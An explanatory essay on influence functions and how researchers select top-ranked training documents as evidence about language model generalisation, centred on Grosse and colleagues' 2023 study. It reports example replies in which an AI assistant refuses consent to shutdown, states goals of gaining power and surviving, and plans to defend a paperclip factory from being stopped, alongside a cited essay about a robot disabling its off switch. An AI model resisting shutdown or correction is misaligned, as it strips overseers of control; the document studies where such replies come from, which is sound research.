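# Top-influence training documents as evidence about language models

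## What an influence score is and how a top-k list is made

Training data attribution studies which training documents contributed to a language model's output. One widely used method, the influence function, comes from robust statistics. It gives each document an influence score, which estimates how much adding one more copy of that document to the training set would change the probability of a given output. Researchers rank the documents by score, print a few from the top, and treat them as evidence of how the model generalises, meaning what kind of training text influences its answers to new prompts. Outsiders cannot read the training text of most commercial models, so the printed documents are nearly all the evidence a reader gets.

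*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, contains the best-known example. In it, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refuses and says it would prefer to continue existing and learning. The researchers looked for the training text that most raised the probability of this reply in a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The top result was a science fiction passage about Hal, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *Space Odyssey* novels. The crew is about to leave Hal behind, and Hal asks why they cannot stay. One of them suspects that Hal is lonely and keeps his hand near the cutoff switch. The second result was a story about a man close to death in a desert, facing a snake. For a model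 with 810 million parameters, the top passages were about Anglican bishops in colonial America and an Israeli coalition crisis, and had little in common with the conversation beyond words such as "continue" and "existing".

Grosse and colleagues took the passage about Hal, along with similar cases, as support for the view that the model imitates characters and behaviour found in its training text at a level more abstract than copying sentences. How far a passage from a novel can support such a claim about the model is still an open question. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without chosen kinds of text, and found that high-scoring examples are relevant on average but do not always carry the property under study. Judging this kind of evidence requires knowing what the score measures and how a passage gets to the top of a list.

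### The influence score

A query is a prompt together with the completion whose training sources the researcher is looking for. A document's influence score estimates how much the log-probability of that completion would have changed if the training set had held one more copy of the document. The direct way to measure this is to add the copy, retrain the model and compare, but doing that for every document would take a prohibitive amount of computation, according to Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023).

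Influence functions use a derivative instead of retraining the model. Suppose the training set has N documents, each with weight 1/N, and one of them gets a small extra weight. The implicit function theorem gives the rate at which the best parameters change as that extra weight grows from zero, and the chain rule converts this into the rate of change of the completion's log-probability. Adding a copy of the document corresponds to an extra weight of 1/N, and deleting one corresponds to -1/N, so the first-order estimates for adding and removing a document are equal in size and opposite in sign.

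For a document d, the formula that Grosse and colleagues use is

$$
I(d) \approx -\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\text{completion}\mid\text{prompt};\theta)^{\top}\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(d,\theta)
$$

where θ stands for the parameters as training left them and L for the loss, the model's prediction error on a text. The expression is a rate, and multiplying it by 1/N gives the predicted effect of one copy.

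The left factor is the query gradient. It has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the completion's log-probability would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The right factor is the document gradient, which gives the corresponding rate of change for the prediction error on the document. The minus sign is there because training moves parameters to reduce error. The score is positive when the step from training on the document points the same way as the step that would make the completion more likely. It is negative when the two steps point in opposite directions, in which case the document makes the completion less likely.

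The formula places the inverse of G + λI between the query gradient and the training document's gradient, where G is a curvature matrix and λI is a small damping term that keeps the inversion well behaved. Curvature measures how sharply the error over the whole training set rises when the parameters move in a given direction. A single document can shift the parameters much less in steep directions, where the rest of the data holds them in place, than in flat ones. Suppose a model has two parameters and the query gradient is (2, 1). Training on document X pushes the parameters along (3, 0), and training on document Y pushes them along (0, 1). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 6 for X and 1 for Y. If the curvature is 10 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, dividing by it gives 0.6 for X and 2 for Y, so Y now ranks above X.

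The curvature matrix of a model with billions of parameters is too large to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and breaks each layer's matrix into small factors that are easy to invert. They apply it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and leave the attention layers fixed. In tests on the 810-million-parameter model, they also compared raw gradients without the curvature matrix, and the top sequences had no noticeable relation to the query.

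A document's gradient adds up contributions from all its tokens (words or pieces of words), and a token that the model predicts with probability p contributes in proportion to 1 − p. A well-learned fact therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient of a document that states it, so the source of a fact can rank low. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts so that they knew which documents were the true sources. In one case, a true source ranked 582nd of 1,000 with the standard loss and first with a loss that removes the 1 − p factor.

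### What the number means

Scores are in units of log-probability, so a score of 1 means that one more copy of the document would multiply the probability of the whole completion by e, about 2.7. Most printed scores are far smaller. In another query from Grosse and colleagues, the assistant argues against trading a little harm for extra helpfulness. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the printed passage discusses how to design the objectives of AI agents. It scores 0.126, so one more copy would raise the probability of the reply by about 13 percent. For the 810-million-parameter model, the printed passage is a comment about parody and misinformation that shares the phrase "a race to the bottom" with the reply. It scores 0.681, so one more copy would nearly double the probability. A larger score therefore doesn't indicate a closer connection in meaning, at least across models.

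Some researchers change this unit. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) divides each score by the completion's information content, which is its negative log-probability in nats, so that completions of different lengths can be compared. A raw score of 1 for a 50-nat completion becomes 0.02 per nat. Sindlinger and colleagues instead scale the gradients to unit length so that documents with unusually large gradients don't dominate. Their score is a cosine similarity, which can be used to rank documents but not to predict a particular change in probability.

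Even in its original unit, an influence score describes something narrower than the effect of retraining. The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters, but neural networks usually have many equally good settings, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the parameters would shift if one slightly reduced the error on the document while penalising any move away from the trained model's parameters and outputs. They check the scores' accuracy against this local target, not against retrained models. They say that they do not test how well the target captures the training phenomena of interest, and they expect it to miss changes such as the formation of new circuits inside the network.

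Full retraining has problems as a standard too. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the effect of leaving out one document varies greatly with chance differences between training runs, and that measuring it can miss the combined effect of a group of documents. An influence score is best understood as an estimate of roughly how much more or less likely the completion would become if the finished model's parameters moved slightly in the direction that training on the document would move them.

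### Why researchers score only part of the corpus

The formula needs a gradient for every document, and computing one means running the model forwards and backwards over the text, much as in training. Grosse and colleagues estimated that computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which in 2023 meant millions of dollars, and that a naive approach would repeat this expense for every query. Researchers therefore score only a subset, called the scan, which they choose in one of two ways.

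One approach is to filter by word overlap. Grosse and colleagues used a variant of TF-IDF, a classical search technique that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They kept the 10,000 best matches for each query and computed influence scores only for those. This saves compute, but as they acknowledge, it biases the result significantly. A document that is related to the query in theme but shares few words with it may never receive a score. And when two queries produce different top documents, it is unclear whether the influence differs or only the word matches.

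Researchers can instead score an unfiltered sample for many queries at once. A document's gradient does not depend on the query, so they can compute it once and compare it with a batch of stored query gradients. Memory limits the size of the batch, because each query gradient is about as large as the part of the model under study. Grosse and colleagues compress the query gradients into low-rank approximations, which lets them store hundreds with negligible error in the scores. Ruis and colleagues use a faster version of the same compression and report a limit of about 80 questions.

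To decide how much unfiltered text to score, Grosse and colleagues took the scores of the ten best documents from the word-overlap filter and estimated how many unfiltered sequences they would have to score to find ten at least as high. The answer was about 5 million for most queries, and they scanned at least 10 million to be safe. A scan of that size is a fair match for the filter, but it covers only part of the corpus, and they expected to have missed sequences more influential than the ones they printed. "Most influential" in a printed caption therefore means most influential among the documents scored. For a corpus of one trillion tokens, a scan of 2.5 billion covers 0.25%. If the scan is a random draw, the chance that it contains the single most influential document in the corpus is also 0.25%.

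### A toy ranking

Suppose a researcher studies the prompt "The capital of Australia is" with the completion "Canberra" and scans six documents. The scores below are invented.

| Document | Influence score | Effect of one more copy on the completion's probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a recipe for lamb stew | 0.00 | none | 5 |
| B: a quiz page that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia | −0.04 | × 0.96 | 6 |
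| C: a travel article that names Canberra as the capital of Australia | 0.08 | × 1.08 | 1 |
| D: a list of world capitals | 0.03 | × 1.03 | 3 |
| E: an essay on why some countries build new seats of government, with no mention of Australia | 0.05 | × 1.05 | 2 |
| F: a Java program | 0.01 | × 1.01 | 4 |

The top-k list is the k documents with the highest scores, so the top 2 here are C and E. From these two, a reader learns that the model's answer has some connection to a plain statement of the fact and to a more general discussion of capital cities. The list leaves out D, which also states the fact, and B, which makes the answer less likely. A reader might take a document like E as evidence of abstract generalisation, but its score is only 0.02 higher than that of a plain list of capitals.

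If a word-overlap filter runs before the ranking, documents B, C and D pass because they share "capital", "Australia" or "Canberra" with the query. The filter drops A, E and F before any gradients are computed. The top 2 become C and D, so the model now appears to rely only on texts that state the fact, even though the model hasn't changed. A document outside the scan has no score, which is different from having a score of zero.

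### The two main studies

Most of the examples that people cite come from two studies, and their designs differ in ways that affect what their lists can show. Both are about models that newer systems have long surpassed.

Grosse and colleagues studied four research models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, all separate from the models behind Claude. Their documents are 512-token sequences from the pretraining data, the general text on which a model first learns to predict the next word. The queries include one-line factual completions, word problems, code, translation, famous quotations and role-play. Many came from conversations with an AI assistant, a larger model that had also been fine-tuned, or trained further to act as an assistant. The influence scores, however, come from the smaller, pretrained models. The Hal passage therefore ranked first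 as a text that makes such a refusal more probable in a smaller model, not in the model that wrote the refusal. Grosse and colleagues present their results as evidence about how a response became part of a model's repertoire before fine-tuning, and they are unsure how far the conclusions apply to the full-sized model. They also left out some high-ranked sequences when choosing which to print.

Ruis and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, asked whether a model working through a mathematical problem retrieves answers it has seen or applies a procedure it has learned. They used two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, both trained on the same data. They scanned 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in all. They went through the training data in the order the models had seen it and drew six examples at random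 from each batch, so that the sample would resemble the full data in its mix of sources and its timing.

The researchers gave each model 100 queries. Forty required reasoning. Of these, 20 asked for the slope of a line through two points and were shared by both models, while the other 20 were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger. The researchers chose only task types on which the model got at least 80 percent right. Another 40 queries asked for facts, half of which the model got right and half wrong. The last 20 were control queries, which look like the others but need neither reasoning nor recall. One states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for its slope. Another says that the tallest mountain on an invented planet is as high as Everest, gives the height, and asks how tall the mountain is. These queries are more systematic than those Grosse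 and colleagues used, and they allow comparisons between groups of questions as well as readings of single documents. The study has the same gap over fine-tuning, though in a milder form. The completions and query gradients come from the fine-tuned versions of the two models, the document gradients come from the versions before fine-tuning, and the calculation ignores the fine-tuning data.

In both cases the corpus is private, meaning that its developer neither publishes it nor opens it to outside search. Readers cannot repeat the ranking, look up the documents just below the printed ones, or draw a random sample for comparison. They also cannot count similar documents in the corpus, so they cannot tell whether a passage like the one about Hal is rare or one of thousands of its kind. Ruis and colleagues released their queries, completions and selected documents, but not the 5 million documents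 they ranked. For the shutdown query, Grosse and colleagues printed ten sequences from the 52-billion-parameter model's ranking, after scanning at least ten million.

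## The choices between a ranked corpus and a printed example

The scores account for only part of the reduction from millions of scanned sequences to the ten printed for the shutdown query. Before computing any score, Grosse and colleagues picked a conversation, a model and a portion of the corpus. Afterwards they set aside some high-scoring documents, decided which rank to print, cut the text to fit the page and wrote a caption. Each of these selection steps determines which queries, documents or passages a reader sees. Such choices are unavoidable, but Grosse and colleagues disclose most of theirs, so their paper is a good place to see how each one affects the printed evidence.

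### Query, model and scan

The paper's appendix lists 29 queries, which Grosse and colleagues describe as a diverse range without giving a rule for choosing them. They must have run others, because one of their analyses averages over 50 queries. In three of the listed queries, an early version of the assistant had answered like a misaligned AI. The prompts were the shutdown request, a request for a plan to make paperclips, and the question "What are your goals?" Starting from such replies is a reasonable way to study a worrying behaviour, but each list of documents is specific to one striking reply, and a milder reply to the same prompt would have had its own list.

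For their reasoning queries, Ruis and colleagues kept only the types of problem that a model solved reliably, and left out any question that required it to write a fraction. This rule depends on the model's accuracy and not on the documents, so a researcher cannot use it to favour queries whose top documents look good. However, it limits the findings to problems that the models already handled well.

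The choice of model matters as much. Nearly all the passages that Grosse and colleagues print come from the smallest and largest of their four models, where the contrast between shared words and shared themes is sharp. The contrast is less clear in the 6.4-billion-parameter model, one of the two in between. For the query in which the assistant refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness, that model's top document is an article on commercial uses of AI, the second is about herpes viruses, and the fourth is a review of a baby monitor.

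Researchers can also restrict the calculation to part of a model. When asked "What are your goals?", an assistant replied that it wanted to gain power and "survive and thrive". Grosse and colleagues ranked documents for this reply separately for the lower, middle and upper thirds of the layers, and printed all three rankings. The top document for the upper third was a business text about learning organisations that contains the words "survive and thrive". The top document for the middle third was an essay about a robot that disables its off switch so that it can finish fetching coffee. Middle layers tended to give the most abstract results, so printing only their ranking would make the model's generalisation look more abstract than the other two rankings suggest.

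The top result also depends on how many sequences are scanned. In a side experiment on the 810-million-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues scored only 100,000 sequences for the shutdown query. A speech about the 300 Spartans, who went into battle knowing they would not return, ranked first, whereas the passage about colonial bishops came first in the full scan. They explain the Spartan passage by the phrase "as long as possible", which also occurs in the assistant's reply. A reader who saw only that passage might instead notice its theme of facing death, which is close to the theme Grosse and colleagues find in the large model's list.

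### Scores and filters

Every list in the paper leaves out documents with negative scores, so text that makes a refusal to be shut down less likely never appears, however strong its effect.

Researchers may also rescale the scores before ranking. Ruis and colleagues divide by the information content of the completion, which does not change the order of documents for a given query because every score is divided by the same number. Dividing by the size of each document's gradient can change the order. Suppose, ignoring curvature, that one query has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Document A has the gradient (3, 0), so it is relevant to the first query, and document B has the gradient (0, 3), so it is relevant to the second. Document C is an odd text that the model predicts badly, and its gradient is (5, 5). C scores 5 on both queries and tops both lists, while A and B score 3 on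 their own queries. After division by gradient length, C scores about 0.71 and A and B score 1, so each query's relevant document ranks first.

*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (C. Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) cites a 2020 finding by Elnaz Barshan and colleagues that influence functions tend to give high scores to the same small set of training examples whatever the test case, and that many of these are outliers or mislabelled. It also cites later work in which the examples that ranked highly across many test cases tended to be ones that the model predicted poorly. Such an outlier can top the list for a query while giving the reader almost no information about that query.

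This earlier work studied other models, so it does not prove that the lists in Grosse and colleagues have the same fault. For the 52-billion-parameter model, none of the ten sequences printed for the shutdown query is among the five printed for the paperclips query. This is weak evidence against a shared outlier at the very top, and it covers only two of the 29 queries.

Other lists in the paper do seem to result from outliers. For one query, a word problem about babysitting wages, the 810-million-parameter model's top document is about a German politician and has a score of 9.924. Taken literally, that score means one more copy of the document would make the worked solution about 20,000 times more probable. The next five documents are all computer code, with scores from 4.1 to 6.1.

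Grosse and colleagues deal with suspicious documents by looking at how influence spreads over the tokens in a sequence. They had noticed that a sequence often seemed irrelevant when a handful of tokens carried nearly all its influence. They therefore compute

$$
\frac{\lVert a\rVert_2}{\lVert a\rVert_1}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|}
$$

where each entry of a is the influence that comes from one token. The ratio is 1 if a single token carries everything, about 0.71 if two tokens share it equally, 0.58 for three tokens and 0.04 for all 512. Grosse and colleagues treat a document as spurious if the ratio is above 2/3. In practice the filter removes documents whose influence sits almost entirely on one or two tokens.

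The researchers do not know whether the documents their filter removes reflect errors in the algorithm or real patterns of influence. If some of the patterns are real, the filter hides part of how the model works. The filter also affects how much a reader can conclude from the remaining documents. The researchers chose it because it tends to catch documents that look irrelevant, so the remaining documents will look more relevant than the raw ranking did, even if the model is the same.

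The token scores behind the filter are also rough. Grosse and colleagues caution that a token's score does not correspond exactly to its influence. For the query "Water is composed of", their simple method gives a high score to the word "of" in the top document, while two alternative methods shift the weight to "water" and "hydrogen". The choice of method could therefore determine whether a document near the cutoff passes the filter.

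The filter can also miss junk pages that repeat one word hundreds of times, because the influence can spread over all the copies and keep the ratio low. Grosse and colleagues treated such pages inconsistently on the 810-million-parameter model. For a word problem about selling hair clips, they skipped five documents by hand because the documents only repeated tokens such as "add". For the paperclips query, they printed a page that consists mostly of the word "paper" repeated.

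### Rank, crop and caption

Unless they say otherwise, Grosse and colleagues print the highest-scoring sequence that passes the filter. Several figures depart from the raw ranking, only some of them with a notice. The table compares the scores printed in the figures with those in the appendices.

| Query and model size | Passage in the figure | Higher-scoring passages not in the figure | What the caption discloses |
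|---|---|---|---|
| Clips problem, 52 billion | A worked sum about numbers of friends (0.081) | A trigonometry lesson (0.083) | It is the second-ranked passage, shown "for illustration" |
| Binary search code, 52 billion | A binary search in Java (0.015) | Python code (0.018), a quick sort (0.016) and a further document (0.027) | It is third after the filter, chosen "to highlight an interesting case" |
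| Paperclips, 52 billion | An essay on machine self-awareness (0.075) | An essay on a paperclip game, the simulation argument, and an interview about abolishing suffering | It is the fourth-ranked passage, shown "for illustration" |
| Clips problem, 810 million | A legal text about clips on a hoist (0.411) | Five texts of repeated tokens, one of them at 1.089 | Five skipped as spurious |
| Trade-off query, 810 million | A comment on parody (0.681) | A musing on the Book of Revelation (0.790) | Nothing specific |
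| Inflation, 810 million | An economics textbook (0.122) | At least six documents (0.151 to 0.190) | Nothing specific |
| Binary search code, 810 million | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C (0.149) | Three documents (0.157 to 0.277) | Nothing specific |

The filter probably explains the last three rows, since the general rule applies wherever a caption doesn't mention filtering. Readers can check this in the appendix tables, which mark filtered documents in grey, but few will, because they have to match scores between a figure and a table many pages later.

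The inflation query shows why the rank matters. Its prompt is "Inflation is often measured using" and its completion is "the Consumer Price Index". The passage in the figure is a clear textbook explanation that states this fact. The documents ranked above it include German stock market news, a set of headlines from Pakistan and an article that compares the market to an LSD trip. A reader who saw only the figure would conclude that the small model drew on a relevant source, but the documents at the top of the raw list look more like loose matches on the word "inflation".

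Cropping can make a passage look more focused than it is. Grosse and colleagues cropped the sequences in their opening figure and print most of them in full in an appendix. The opening figure shows only the few sentences around "accustomed to existing" from the passage about bishops. They left the text whole in the figure for the paperclips query, and that sequence switches halfway through from an essay on machine self-awareness to an article on climate change and gender. A single training sequence can hold pieces of two unrelated texts. If they had cropped this one, readers would have seen only the half about AI. Ruis and colleagues go further in their summary figure, which shows redacted versions of real documents. The caption places these documents in the top 50 for their queries without giving exact ranks.

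The description around a passage is the last selection step. In their discussion of the shutdown query, Grosse and colleagues write that the large model's influential sequences are largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living being. The ten in the appendix are more mixed:

1. Hal and the crew.
2. The man and the snake.
3. An allegory in which geometric shapes discuss a one-dimensional world.
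4. A blog post attacking a US intelligence estimate on jihadist movements.
5. A chatbot's stock replies about emotions.
6. A story in which an alien weighs whether humans may "continue existing".
7. A story about a digital assistant that freezes its owner's bank cards.
8. An account of a truck bought with a worthless voucher.
9. A forum thread in which a machine visitor answers questions.
10. An argument about consent, organ donation and abortion.

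Three of these fit the description well, and the chatbot's replies come close. The researchers may have had a longer list in mind, and they are more careful in their appendix caption, where they write only that many of the sequences touch on survival instincts and interactions with AI. The seventh entry in the small model's list is also suggestive. It is a dialogue about souls that want to remain on Earth, although Grosse and colleagues describe that list as only vaguely related to the query, if at all.

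### Mechanical lists, departures and cherry-picking

Critics and defenders of printed examples often run together four things that deserve separate names.

For a mechanical top-k list, researchers fix a rule before reading the documents, covering the query, model, scan, score and any automatic filter, and then print the first k documents whatever they contain. In a disclosed departure, they print something the rule would not have produced and tell the reader, ideally with its rank and the passages they skipped. If they don't tell the reader, the departure is undisclosed, though it may be an oversight. Cherry-picking means choosing examples because they support a conclusion while withholding comparable ones that would weaken it.

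Cherry-picking can happen even when a fixed rule selects the documents, because it depends on why a choice was made and what the reader never sees. Even if each printed document is the top-ranked one for its query, a researcher could run 50 queries, print the results for the five that look best, and never mention the other 45.

The selection of documents is close to mechanical in the ten-document lists for the shutdown query and in the appendix tables that give the six highest-scoring documents, including filtered ones, for each of seven queries and three model sizes. The main reservation about the figures that follow the default rule is that the researchers designed the filter after seeing which documents looked irrelevant.

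Three examples from the large model show passages ranked second, third and fourth instead of first. The caption for the binary search example is worded as if it were the only exception ("Unlike our other examples"), but the clips and paperclips examples also show lower-ranked passages. This error matters little, since each caption gives the rank of its passage.

The opening figure is a borderline case, since it only partly discloses a departure from the ranking. Besides Hal and the man with the snake, it contains a third passage for the large model, in which a person's body, brain and stomach argue during a bout of chronic illness. A heading in the figure shows that this passage came from the separate search that first filters by shared words. The introduction, however, calls it "the third sequence" and groups it with the other two as sharing a theme. Someone who reads only the text will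 take it for the third-ranked document in the same scan. That document was the allegory about geometric shapes.

The binary search example is the most open to the charge of cherry-picking, because Grosse and colleagues chose it for its content. It shows the large model drawing on another implementation of the same algorithm, which suits their claim that larger models draw on text related in meaning. But the two passages they passed over were also code, and they print both in an appendix, so the choice made the example more striking without hiding contrary evidence. The paperclips choice is similar. The first-ranked passage discusses a game in which the player turns the universe into paperclips, which is a more literal connection to the query. Printing the fourth-ranked passage instead makes the influence look more abstract, but the appendix has all five.

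The irregularities do not all favour the paper's main claim, that larger models generalise in more sophisticated ways. Printing a page of repeated "paper" makes the small model look crude, but skipping five documents of the same kind for the clips problem makes it look a little better. Printing the textbook passage for the inflation query also makes the small model look better than it should.

The trade-off query shows how cherry-picking from the same data could have misled readers. The small model's top six documents include one that discusses the dangers of AI and a race to the bottom, while the large model's top six include a story about a slug that believes it is a snail without a shell. A figure that paired these two would suggest that the small model generalises by theme and the large one does not. Its caption could truthfully call both passages "influential", since both rank high.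 Grosse and colleagues did the opposite, and readers can see from their tables that the misleading pairing was possible. The crowdworkers they hired to describe these documents judged most of them relevant to the queries.

### Why a strict top-k list is still a selected sample

Even if a team avoids these problems by fixing the queries in advance, applying no filter and printing the first ten documents in full, the list still consists of documents chosen for being extreme. It gives no information about document 11 or about a typical document among the other ten million. Grosse and colleagues stress that each sequence contributes little and that a great many contribute to the assistant's replies.

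Ranking also selects for overestimates. Scores are estimates, so two documents that each have a true influence of 0.05 might score 0.08 and 0.02. The first may make the list, with a printed score that is too high, and the second won't. Among millions of documents, the top places will hold more than their share of overestimates. Globally influential outliers add to the problem, because their high scores come from the size of their gradients and have little to do with the query.

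The top documents may also repeat one another, so a list of five may provide less than five separate pieces of evidence. Schoenegger and Roth examined this in three small open models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They scored a random 86,600 of the fine-tuning examples for each of 1,000 test prompts. For one prompt, they compared several ways of choosing five examples from the same scores. The five highest-scoring examples included some with nearly identical prompts.

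Their alternative picks from the 100 highest-scoring examples and trades influence against coverage, meaning how well the chosen examples represent the rest of the 100. A setting called λ controls the balance, from the plain ranking at 0 to coverage alone at 1. Two of the near-duplicates remained at 0.25, and only one at 0.5 and 0.75. At 1, the selection shared no example with the plain top five. The model, prompt and scores stayed the same throughout, so changing the selection rule was enough to replace every document a reader would see. On their measure of relevance, which is how well the gradients of the chosen examples can reconstruct the gradient of the test case, the plain top-ranked selections often did worse than random ones.

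## What kinds of claim a few top documents can support

A short list of top documents can be good evidence even though it depends heavily on how researchers made it. "A passage about a ship's computer ranked first for this refusal" is a claim about a ranking, and anyone who trusts the calculation can accept it. "The model refuses because it imitates science fiction" is a claim about how a model with 52 billion parameters came to behave as it does. Grosse and colleagues make both kinds of claim, and the same few documents support some of them much better than others.

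### Four kinds of claim

An existence claim states that something happens at least once. For the shutdown query, one such claim is that some high-scoring text shares the theme of the refusal but almost none of its wording. The passage about Hal is enough to establish this, whatever the unprinted documents contain. Cherry-picking doesn't weaken an existence claim, because the claim doesn't depend on how common the example is. But the example must come from the training data, and its high score must not be an estimation error, which is a real risk when a ranking favours overestimates.

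A comparison claim is a claim that two models, or two groups of queries, differ in some respect. For example, Grosse and colleagues claim that larger models draw on text with a more abstract relation to the query. A fair test needs the same queries, scan and filter for each model. It also needs far more than one document from each, so that a single odd passage can't decide the result. Whoever judges how abstract a document is should not know which model's results it came from.

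Grosse and colleagues have better evidence than the pairs of passages in their figures. In one query, a user with an invented illness asks the assistant to reply with falsehoods, and the assistant describes Justin Bieber's record as prime minister of Canada. For the 810-million-parameter model, all of the top 50 documents contain words from the reply, such as "Nickelback". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the researchers describe the top 50 as containing political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. In another test, they translated the shutdown query and "Water is composed of" into Korean and Turkish, then rescored each query's top ten English sequences against the translations. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, and their influence grew with model size. This test produces a number, so nobody has to judge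 abstractness, but it covers only two queries. The pattern also depends on the type of query. For simple factual completions, Grosse and colleagues report that the top 100 documents often contain the needed fact at every model size.

A general claim describes how a model usually behaves. Supporting one requires a count over a known, representative set of cases, including any counterexamples. "Typical answers are not copies of training text" is a general claim, and so is "role-play comes from imitation" if it is meant to cover more than the three conversations the researchers examined.

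A causal claim is that some training text produced a behaviour. An influence score estimates a causal effect, but only the effect of adding one more copy of one document. The claim that science fiction taught a model to resist shutdown is about thousands of documents over a whole training run. To test it directly, researchers would train models with and without those documents and check whether removing other text has less effect.

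### Do ordinary answers copy the training data?

Grosse and colleagues ask whether the assistant's answers simply repeat training text. Their argument has four steps:

1. If an answer copied a document, even with a good deal of rewording, the two would share many words, so a word-overlap filter would keep the document for scoring.
2. The influence calculation would then give that document a high score.
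3. The researchers examined numerous answers from the assistant and found no clear case of copying, such as a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph.
4. Typical answers therefore do not come from direct copying.

They tested the second step with a positive control, where they already knew the answer. They chose six famous passages or quotations that the assistant could complete, including the Gettysburg Address and the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, and ran the influence calculation on unfiltered training data. Each time, the top documents contained the exact passage. The top 100 documents for these queries all held nearly identical text for every model they studied.

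The control shows that influence functions can detect at least some copying. It also shows why a document's rank matters more than the size of its score. Even an exact copy can score low, because one more copy of a line changes little in a model that already predicts it almost perfectly. The top document for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the top document for the Tolstoy sentence, a book review that quotes it in full, scored only 0.009.

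However, famous passages are the easiest copied text to find. If 100 documents in a scan contain the same speech, the corpus holds a great many copies of it. An unfiltered scan would probably miss a blog post that appears only once. Searching among documents that share words with the query is a better way to find such a post, but Grosse and colleagues ran their control on the unfiltered scan, so the control tests a somewhat different procedure from the search for copied answers. The word-overlap filter would almost certainly keep the source of an answer copied whole, but it might drop the source of one borrowed sentence in a long answer, because it ranks documents by their overlap with the entire query.

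The third step also has a gap, because the researchers say "numerous" instead of giving a count and do not say how they chose the answers. Even if they had drawn 100 answers at random, a model that copied in 3 percent of its answers would have about a 5 percent chance of showing no copies in that sample, so finding none would not rule out occasional copying.

Grosse and colleagues' conclusion stays within most of these limits. They write that direct copying seems unlikely for typical answers, and that the model may have memorised text in subtler ways that they could not detect. In that form the argument is fairly strong, because if the model had copied an answer from one document, that document should stand out at the top of the list. Finding no such document is therefore evidence against copying.

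### Does role-play come from imitation or planning?

Grosse and colleagues also ask what produces the assistant's misaligned replies to the shutdown request, the paperclips request and the question about its goals. The paperclips plan, for example, included defending the factory from attempts to stop it. At one extreme, a model could combine phrases without regard for their meaning. At the other, it could simulate an agent in detail and work out how that agent would reach its goals. They consider this second possibility rather implausible for models of that time. Between these extremes, a model could have learned how certain characters tend to behave without understanding why.

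Their case for imitation runs as follows:

1. If the replies came from imitation, the top documents would contain examples or descriptions of similar behaviour.
2. If they came from planning, some top documents would concern complex plans.
3. For the largest model, the top documents are mostly science fiction about lifelike AI for the shutdown query, and almost entirely articles on the dangers of powerful AI for the other two. None that the researchers saw concerned complex plans.
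4. Imitation therefore explains the replies, and Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation, gives no reason to add planning.

The third step is weaker for the shutdown query than the description suggests, because only three or four of the ten printed documents fit that description well. The second step matters more, and Grosse and colleagues question it. They call their results "weak evidence" against planning and say they cannot rule it out. They point out that if a model had learned to plan, the influence could come from a great many examples, none of them near the top.

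With that concession, the absence of documents about complex plans is much weaker evidence for imitation, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a reader starts at even odds between imitation and planning, and that such a document would never appear in the printed list under imitation. If one would appear 90 percent of the time under planning, its absence should raise the reader's confidence in imitation to about 91 percent. If one would appear only 30 percent of the time, because planning's sources are so numerous, its absence should raise that confidence to only about 59 percent. The reader can't tell from the list which of these rates is closer to the truth.

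The documents that did appear are also weaker evidence than they seem. The paperclips prompt tells the model to think like "a superintelligent goal-directed agent", and that vocabulary is more common in articles about AI risk than in almost any other text. A model that planned its reply would still need to know what the words mean, so these articles could rank high whether or not the model planned its reply. Telling the two cases apart would require comparing these documents with the top documents for replies on the same subject that lack the troubling behaviour.

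One of the top documents also fits more than one category. For the question "What are your goals?", the highest-scoring passage in the 52-billion-parameter model is the essay about a robot that fetches coffee. It explains that a machine with a purpose will want to preserve itself, because it cannot achieve the purpose if it is dead. The passage describes how an AI might behave, which supports imitation, but it also shows how to reason from a goal to the steps that the goal requires. A model that learned from it could have picked up the conclusion, the reasoning or both.

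Choosing between the two explanations therefore depends heavily on Occam's razor, which favors the simpler one when both fit the evidence equally well. But it is unclear which is simpler here. Grosse and colleagues found no nearly identical sentences in the training data, so they conclude that any imitation happens at a high level of abstraction. Imitating an agent well at that level might require representing what the agent wants and how it could get it.

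The evidence counts against the idea that the model pieced these replies together from surface forms, and it supports the view that text about AI and survival contributed to them. The summary of findings near the start of the paper goes further, suggesting imitation "rather than sophisticated planning", but the later discussion is more tentative.

### Word order and the reversal curse

Grosse and colleagues' argument about word order also began with a list of top documents. For the query "The first President of the United States was", completed with "George Washington", they noticed that the influential documents consistently mentioned the office before the name. This held in the larger models even when the wording varied a good deal. The pattern suggested that a document stating the same fact in the opposite order would have little influence, and the researchers tested this instead of relying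 on the list.

Researchers invented facts that no model could have learned, so any influence had to come from the new text. One test used the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff". In the other, a substance named gleem was composed of "hydrogenium and oxium". The researchers wrote many short training sequences and measured the influence of each. A reworded sequence still had high influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Removing the name brought the influence close to zero, and changing the meaning reduced it.

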